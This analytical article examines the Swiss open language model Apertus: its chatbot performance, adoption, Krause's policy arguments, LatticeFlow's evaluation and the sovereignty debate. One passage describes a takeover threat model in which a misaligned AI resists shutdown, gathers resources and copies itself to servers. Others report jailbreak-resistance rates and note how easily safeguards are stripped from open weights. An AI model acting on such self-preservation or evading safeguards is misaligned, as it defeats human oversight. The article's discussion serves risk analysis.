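Apertus gave more good answers after the update but fewer acceptable ones. Liip says this is because version 1.5 more often declines to answer when the documents don't clearly contain the information. Refusals also lower the faithfulness score because they use nothing from the documents.

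The size of the improvement is uncertain. In an earlier post about the same chatbot, Liip reported that 59% of Apertus 1.0's answers were good in October 2025 and 63% in June 2026, which is as high as version 1.5's result. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average of 40% for January to June, and Liip doesn't explain the difference.

Liip also had one person put the same 20 questions to each system. Apertus's average score rose from 4.40 to 4.70, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.15. But the whole gain came from three questions that asked who the chatbot was and whether it spoke English and French. On the 15 questions that were not about the chatbot, the average fell from 4.67 to 4.53. The drop means little with so few questions, but the test gives no evidence that version 1.5 is better at answering questions about Zurich.

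Some of the failures came from retrieval rather than from Apertus itself. The two systems use different retrieval models, and the one paired with Apertus ranked statistics from 2010 to 2013 above the current population page. Liip also gives Apertus only 16,000 tokens of retrieved text per question, compared with 32,000 for Luna, so the old files left no room for newer pages. Apertus gave a more recent population figure than before, but with the wrong date. When asked who the mayor was, it answered that the documents did not contain the name, which Liip also attributes to retrieval. "How old is the city of Zurich?" scored 2 in English and 6 in German, probably because the retrieval model is poor at matching English questions to German pages.

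Other failures came from the model. When asked about the rules for the city's waste dump, version 1.0 gave a detailed answer that scored 6, while version 1.5 asked what kind of waste the user meant and scored 3. Liip did not run Apertus with Luna's retrieval software and the same amount of text, so these tests don't show how much of the remaining gap is due to the model.

The text allowance is smaller because Liip pays about four times as much per token for Apertus as for Luna. By September 2026, Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

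### Who uses Apertus

By September 2026, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Community lead Oleg Lavrovsky told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project and more than 100 adapted versions. The true number of deployments is probably higher, since nobody has to report one, but downloads are a poor guide to it because one user can download a model many times.

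The best-documented deployment is in the canton of Ticino, which is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus. The migration office, which handles personal documents in several languages, benefits the most. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* reports that the smaller Apertus model scored 90% on the supplier's own benchmark, compared with 91.4% for Meta's Llama Scout. The Apertus model reached 94% after further training for the task. Llama Scout had no such training, so the comparison is uneven, but it shows that a small adapted model can be good enough for a narrow job.

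AI Singapore has used Apertus to build one version of SEA-LION, its models for Southeast Asian languages. Its Leslie Teo told Swissinfo that AI Singapore chose Apertus because researchers need to know exactly what data went into a model. In June 2026 EPFL presented MeditronFO, a fully open framework for building clinical models, which also draws on Apertus. A school in Nigeria uses Apertus to develop lessons in a language that other models largely lack, according to SwissCommunity's *Apertus Switzerland offers the world a Romansh speaking AI model*.

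A partnership with the Swiss company Proton may help develop Apertus. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the researchers will receive feedback volunteered by users of Proton's AI assistant Lumo. The project has had little such data, while companies with popular chatbots collect it constantly.

### A base to build on

Within weeks of the launch, some users called Apertus unusable and complained that it could not answer basic questions. Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models when it came out. This is one practitioner's estimate, but his company sells work based on Apertus, so he has little reason to exaggerate the gap.

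In reply to the critics, Lavrovsky says that Apertus was never meant to rival ChatGPT and is a foundation for others to adapt. CSCS (2026) likewise says in its release statement that the project is not meant to compete with private companies' frontier models. The uses in Ticino, Singapore and medicine support this, since developers adapted Apertus to a particular purpose in each case. But Public AI also offers it to the general public as a chatbot, so people can reasonably judge it as one.

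The reply also leaves out the most important competitors for a foundation model. A developer looking for a model to adapt can download Qwen or Gemma, which are smaller and score higher on most tests. Apertus is mainly useful to those who need documented training data or a language it handles unusually well, such as Romansh. Those advantages have not yet been enough for a customer like Liip, which needs accurate answers at a low price.

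## Krause's arguments for transparent AI in the public interest

The leads of Apertus make most of the public statements about it. Krause's fullest argument under his own name is from 2023, before the Swiss AI Initiative existed, and concerns a proposed pause in AI training. Since then he has sat on a UN advisory body, spoken at events in Davos and been the named expert for an article in favour of a Swiss language model.

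### The case against a pause

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 (Goudarzi, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2023). Krause and Alexander Ilic, executive director of the ETH AI Center, opposed the pause in the ETH News interview *A development freeze would jeopardise transparency*.

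Krause doubted that anyone could enforce a freeze, because companies and governments had too much to gain from continuing. He also thought it would be hard to define what to restrict without distorting competition or holding back useful applications. If governments declared a freeze anyway, developers could carry on in secret. Research that had been largely open would then be hidden, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to learn what data a model was trained on or what biases and errors the data contained. He said there were already signs of this.

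As an alternative, Krause called for basic research into safer AI and for interdisciplinary projects that show how AI can benefit people. Ilic said that researchers should train new language models transparently instead of concentrating on auditing existing ones. Ilic also proposed open datasets for different languages and cultures, because large companies would favour the biggest markets. Ilic's remarks, rather than Krause's, come closest to a plan for Apertus.

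Krause's warning about secrecy does not quite fit the proposal in *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter published by the Future of Life Institute. The letter called for a "public and verifiable" pause by all the main developers, with a government moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. A lab that trained in secret would be breaking the pause, so the dispute is about whether inspectors could catch it.

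Training on this scale is hard to hide completely. It takes thousands of specialised chips and much electricity, and inspectors could check chip sales and data centre records. But in 2023 no inspectors had that power, and better chips and methods keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability. Krause had good reason to doubt that anyone could enforce a six-month pause at short notice, but his stronger claim that nobody could prevent secret training is less convincing.

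Labs have also become more secretive without a freeze. OpenAI released GPT-4 shortly before the letter without disclosing its size or training data. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI companies on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when training data was among the weakest areas. The two years aren't exactly comparable because the questions and the list of companies changed. The increase in secrecy weakens transparency as a reason to reject a freeze, because competition alone was enough to cause it. It doesn't refute Krause, since a freeze might have made secrecy even worse.

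### Misinformation and takeover by machines

Krause told ETH News that misinformation campaigns using generative models were a real risk, although researchers were working on ways to recognise generated text and images. Asked whether fears of mass job losses, or of machines eventually replacing people, were exaggerated, he said it annoyed him that people mixed up risks worth taking seriously, such as misinformation, with "science fiction – our world being taken over by machines". He thought this made it hard to have an informed discussion about the actual risks.

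Many leading AI researchers disagree with Krause about AI takeover. In May 2023, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2024, a group of scientists including three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, warned that "loss of human control or malicious use" of AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity (Fortune, 2024). Hinton and Bengio later joined more than 1,000 people in calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

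Their concern applies even if machines never become conscious or malicious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system cannot reach its goal if people have shut it down. A capable AI with a goal its developers did not intend would therefore have reason to resist control. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* describes how such a system might win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself to servers around the world to avoid human intervention.

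The signatures do not prove that this will happen, and researchers disagree widely about how likely it is. But so many experts take the danger seriously that "science fiction" is a poor description of it.

Krause may have dismissed it because he thought the necessary technology was a long way off. In an earlier interview with the ETH Board, *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, he said that only humans could carry knowledge from one field to another and quickly solve very different kinds of complex problems, and that AI was "very far away" from this. General-purpose models have since learned to write software, answer medical questions and solve research-level mathematics, so that argument is now much weaker. Krause could still argue that misinformation deserves attention first because it is already doing harm, but governments can work on both problems, and independent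 testing of models helps with both.

His later remarks don't show whether he has changed his mind. In 2023 he spoke of AI's "inherent risks and uncertainties" without saying which he meant. In January 2026 he moderated a discussion on trust in AI where Bengio spoke, so he is at least willing to appear with people who hold the opposite view.

The Apertus project took the subject seriously. Its Swiss AI Charter says that an AI should show no sign of self-preservation or power-seeking, the behaviour that worries Bengio and Hinton. Krause advised the project, but no source connects him with that article of the Charter.

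### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 Krause joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, set up to advise on international rules for AI. ELLIS (2023) announced his appointment and that of the Finnish computer scientist Petri Myllymäki. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The members therefore differed on how seriously to take the dangers that Krause had dismissed.

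In LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow Co-Founder, Prof Andreas Krause Joins UN AI Advisory Body*, Krause called globally coordinated governance essential and wanted it to be "unified and inclusive", because AI applications, computing capacity and expertise were spreading to more countries.

The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. To share resources more fairly, it proposed a network of centres that would give researchers access to expertise, computing power and training data, and a global fund for countries that lack them. It also recommended common principles for how countries govern and exchange data. It proposed an international scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards and a small AI office within the UN. It did not recommend a new agency with enforcement powers at that stage. All the members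 produced the report together, so it is weak evidence of what Krause himself thinks about any one proposal.

The proposals on shared computing resemble a project Krause supported publicly. On 17 January 2024 he spoke at the Davos launch of an international computing and AI network, along with CSCS director Thomas Schulthess, a Swiss state secretary and a Kenyan data scientist. Cyber Valley, a German AI research network, described the project's aim as balancing AI development around the world.

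Krause's support for global governance is in some tension with his argument against a pause. If commercial and strategic interests are too strong for governments to enforce a six-month freeze, they could also undermine other international rules. One possible reply is that a freeze requires every leading developer to give up an advantage at the same time, whereas a scientific panel or a shared technical standard can be useful even if some countries stay out. That makes the UN proposals easier to adopt, but it also means they do little to restrain a company or government that refuses to cooperate. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue, neither of which can stop anyone from training a model.

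### The case for a Swiss language model

Some months after Apertus came out, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) published *Compliant by design*, an article on why Switzerland needs its own language model. It lists Krause under "Experts" and names no author. He presumably supplied or checked some of the content, but there is no basis for quoting the wording as his.

SATW expects language models to become basic infrastructure on which whole economies depend, as they now do on the internet. Most of these models come from the United States and China, and SATW is concerned that Europe plays only a secondary part in developing them and has few alternatives of its own. It does not object to people using the American and Chinese models, or to organisations running them on local servers.

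The academy therefore wants scientists to work on the technology directly. It values Apertus partly as training for students, because few elsewhere can work on a modern language model during their studies. It admits that Apertus is far behind its commercial competitors, yet the article's English introduction promises "superior AI", probably a mistranslation of the German *souverän* (sovereign).

Some problems appear only when a model is trained at full size. The suspected learning-rate problem showed up only in the 70-billion-parameter model, and engineers at CSCS learned how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. However, much of the research behind Apertus used small models, including the tests of website opt-outs and of the Goldfish loss, and universities could also study large models that others have already paid to train. SATW says that more than 100 scientists took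 part in the project but gives no figures for how many specialists it has trained. Its argument is a good reason for a university to train a large model occasionally, but a weaker reason to keep paying for a national one, since students could learn many of the same skills on an international project.

### Claims that Apertus is the first and only

SATW wrongly calls Apertus the world's first fully open large language model. In the Apertus technical report, Hernández-Cano and colleagues compare it with earlier fully open models, including OLMo 2 and EuroLLM. EuroLLM also makes it hard to defend Swissinfo's claim that Apertus was the first such model in Europe.

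Others have described Apertus more carefully. In a statement for the project's partner Swisscom (2025), Schlag called it one of the few fully open models of its size, and the first to combine openness, many languages and legal compliance as basic design principles. Sanders and Schneier write that its scale is unprecedented among fully open models and note that the largest OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Even their claim needs qualifying, because the research group LLM360 released K2, a fully open model with 65 billion parameters, in 2024. Apertus is only slightly larger, although its developers trained it on about ten times as much text.

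SATW also says that Apertus is the only large language model fully compatible with the EU AI Act. For an open model below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act mainly requires a summary of the training data and a policy for complying with copyright law. Dozens of other models have such summaries, and SATW cites no court or regulatory decision showing that only Apertus complies.

### Krause's company and the business of trust

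LatticeFlow AI, the company Krause co-founded, made similar claims on the day Apertus was released. The company's *Is Swiss LLM Ready for Enterprise Adoption?* calls itself the "first independent evaluation" of the model and finds it ready for the AI Act. It doesn't mention that a co-founder of the company advised the project, a serious omission in an evaluation that claims to be independent.

Without extra protection, Apertus rejected at most 21.2% of attacks that tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions or safety training. LatticeFlow says this rate is typical of open models. With guardrails, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs or outputs, the rate rose to as much as 99%, while 98.4% of normal requests still went through. The improvement comes mostly from the guardrails, which a company could also put around a different model.

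LatticeFlow ends the evaluation by offering companies help with deploying models securely and in line with the Act. Krause co-founded LatticeFlow, so he presumably benefits if companies and regulators demand more evidence that AI is trustworthy. This interest is relevant to his case for transparency but doesn't make it wrong, and he also argued for trustworthy AI as a researcher.

Krause's ties to LatticeFlow AI are also relevant to his appearances in Davos. According to BrightTALK, the ETH AI Center runs the AI House there with the Berlin company Merantix. BrightTALK also describes a session on safety audits, led by LatticeFlow, where participants concluded that audits and standards were essential. On 20 January 2026, Krause moderated the discussion with Bengio, and LatticeFlow's chief executive, Petar Tsankov, was also on the panel. According to LatticeFlow AI's *AI House Davos 2026*, the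 subject was "trust by evidence", meaning trust based on evidence such as repeatable tests and records that auditors can check. This time the programme listed Krause as both director of the ETH AI Center and a co-founder of LatticeFlow.

He also joined a Davos panel on global AI safety with speakers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the standards organisation ISO and the AI Alliance. RegHorizon (2026), whose managing partner moderated the panel, reports that the speakers discussed certification, audits and technical benchmarks. In a second summary, RegHorizon says the panel concluded that no single measure would be enough and favoured combining research, evidence from industry and international standards. RegHorizon does not attribute a particular view to Krause in either summary.

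### Misuse of open weights

In 2023, Krause argued for transparency so that people could examine training data and find its flaws. Apertus goes further by also letting anyone download and alter the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that developers cannot recall released weights, that users can easily remove the safeguards, and that thousands of models without safeguards are already in circulation.

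Cyberattacks are one of the clearest dangers. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) cites the offensive abilities that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed in tests, and argues that open weights help more people write malware and deceive victims. Ibrahim (2026) writes in *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* that Apertus could help defenders respond to faster and more autonomous attacks, but that criminals can use the same abilities.

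Apertus probably adds little to the danger now, because it is much worse at programming than Qwen or Gemma, and a competent attacker would choose one of those. But this defence is awkward for the project because it weakens as the model improves.

Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge before training. LatticeFlow says the Apertus team did so by filtering its data, but the safety filter described in the technical report targeted toxic language rather than dangerous knowledge.

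Full openness lets outsiders check what a developer filtered out of the training data and study that data to understand why a model behaves dangerously. But it also lets them see what is missing and train it back in, although that takes more work than removing a model's refusals.

SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, an interview with the AI ethicist Ning Wang, warns that every adapted version of Apertus may drift from the values of the original, so governance must "travel with the model". It is hard to see how this would work in practice, because the Apache licence allows anyone to modify Apertus and the project has no technical means of making them keep to the Charter.

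A company could publish its data sources, filters and training records without releasing the model's weights, and this transparency would meet much of Krause's concern from 2023. The case for open weights depends more on independence, since a user who has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer or a foreign government decides.

### Sovereignty on American chips

The main objection to the sovereignty argument is that Apertus depends on foreign hardware, since Alps uses chips from the US company Nvidia. In January 2025 the US government announced limits on chip exports that left Switzerland off the list of countries with unrestricted access, which Swissinfo's *Switzerland’s uphill climb to AI sovereignty* describes as a blow to Swiss research. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, but another government could bring back a similar one. SATW acknowledges the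 problem, saying that Switzerland was fortunate to have bought its chips beforehand.

Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI centre, told Swissinfo that controlling every part of the supply chain was "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". Ilic expects Switzerland to need 20 to 100 times more computing power within ten years. The government spent about CHF 100 million on Alps, so keeping up could become very expensive.

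Supporters reply that a country can be digitally sovereign without being autonomous. Schulthess made this point to Netzwoche, and a publication from BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, defines sovereignty as cooperation and freedom of choice. BFH argues that the danger is real and gives the example of Microsoft blocking the e-mail account of an international court's chief prosecutor after US sanctions. If the US stopped exporting chips, existing ones would keep working, as would a model already on Swiss servers. A ban would mainly threaten the next supercomputer and the models trained on it.

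But this reply also applies to foreign open-weight models. A Swiss hospital or canton could download Alibaba's Qwen, and the company could not switch it off. With Apertus, users also know what the model was trained on, and Switzerland has a group of people who know how to train another one. These are real advantages, but they protect the country less directly than the word "sovereignty" suggests.

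The Federal Chancellery told Swissinfo that sovereign technology needs continuous spending on equipment and staff, and that open-source models offer no extra stability because volunteers around the world maintain them. The point about volunteers does not fit Apertus well, since paid researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL develop it. The concern about continuous spending does apply, because the ETH Board's current grant runs only until 2028.

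Several researchers would rather have countries share the cost. David Shrier and Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London propose a federation in which national AI projects pool data, infrastructure and research. Another group wants an "Airbus for AI", modelled on the aircraft company that European countries built together to compete with American manufacturers. Either plan would let a small country help build larger models than it could afford alone, but its partners would have a say in what data to use and how much to disclose.
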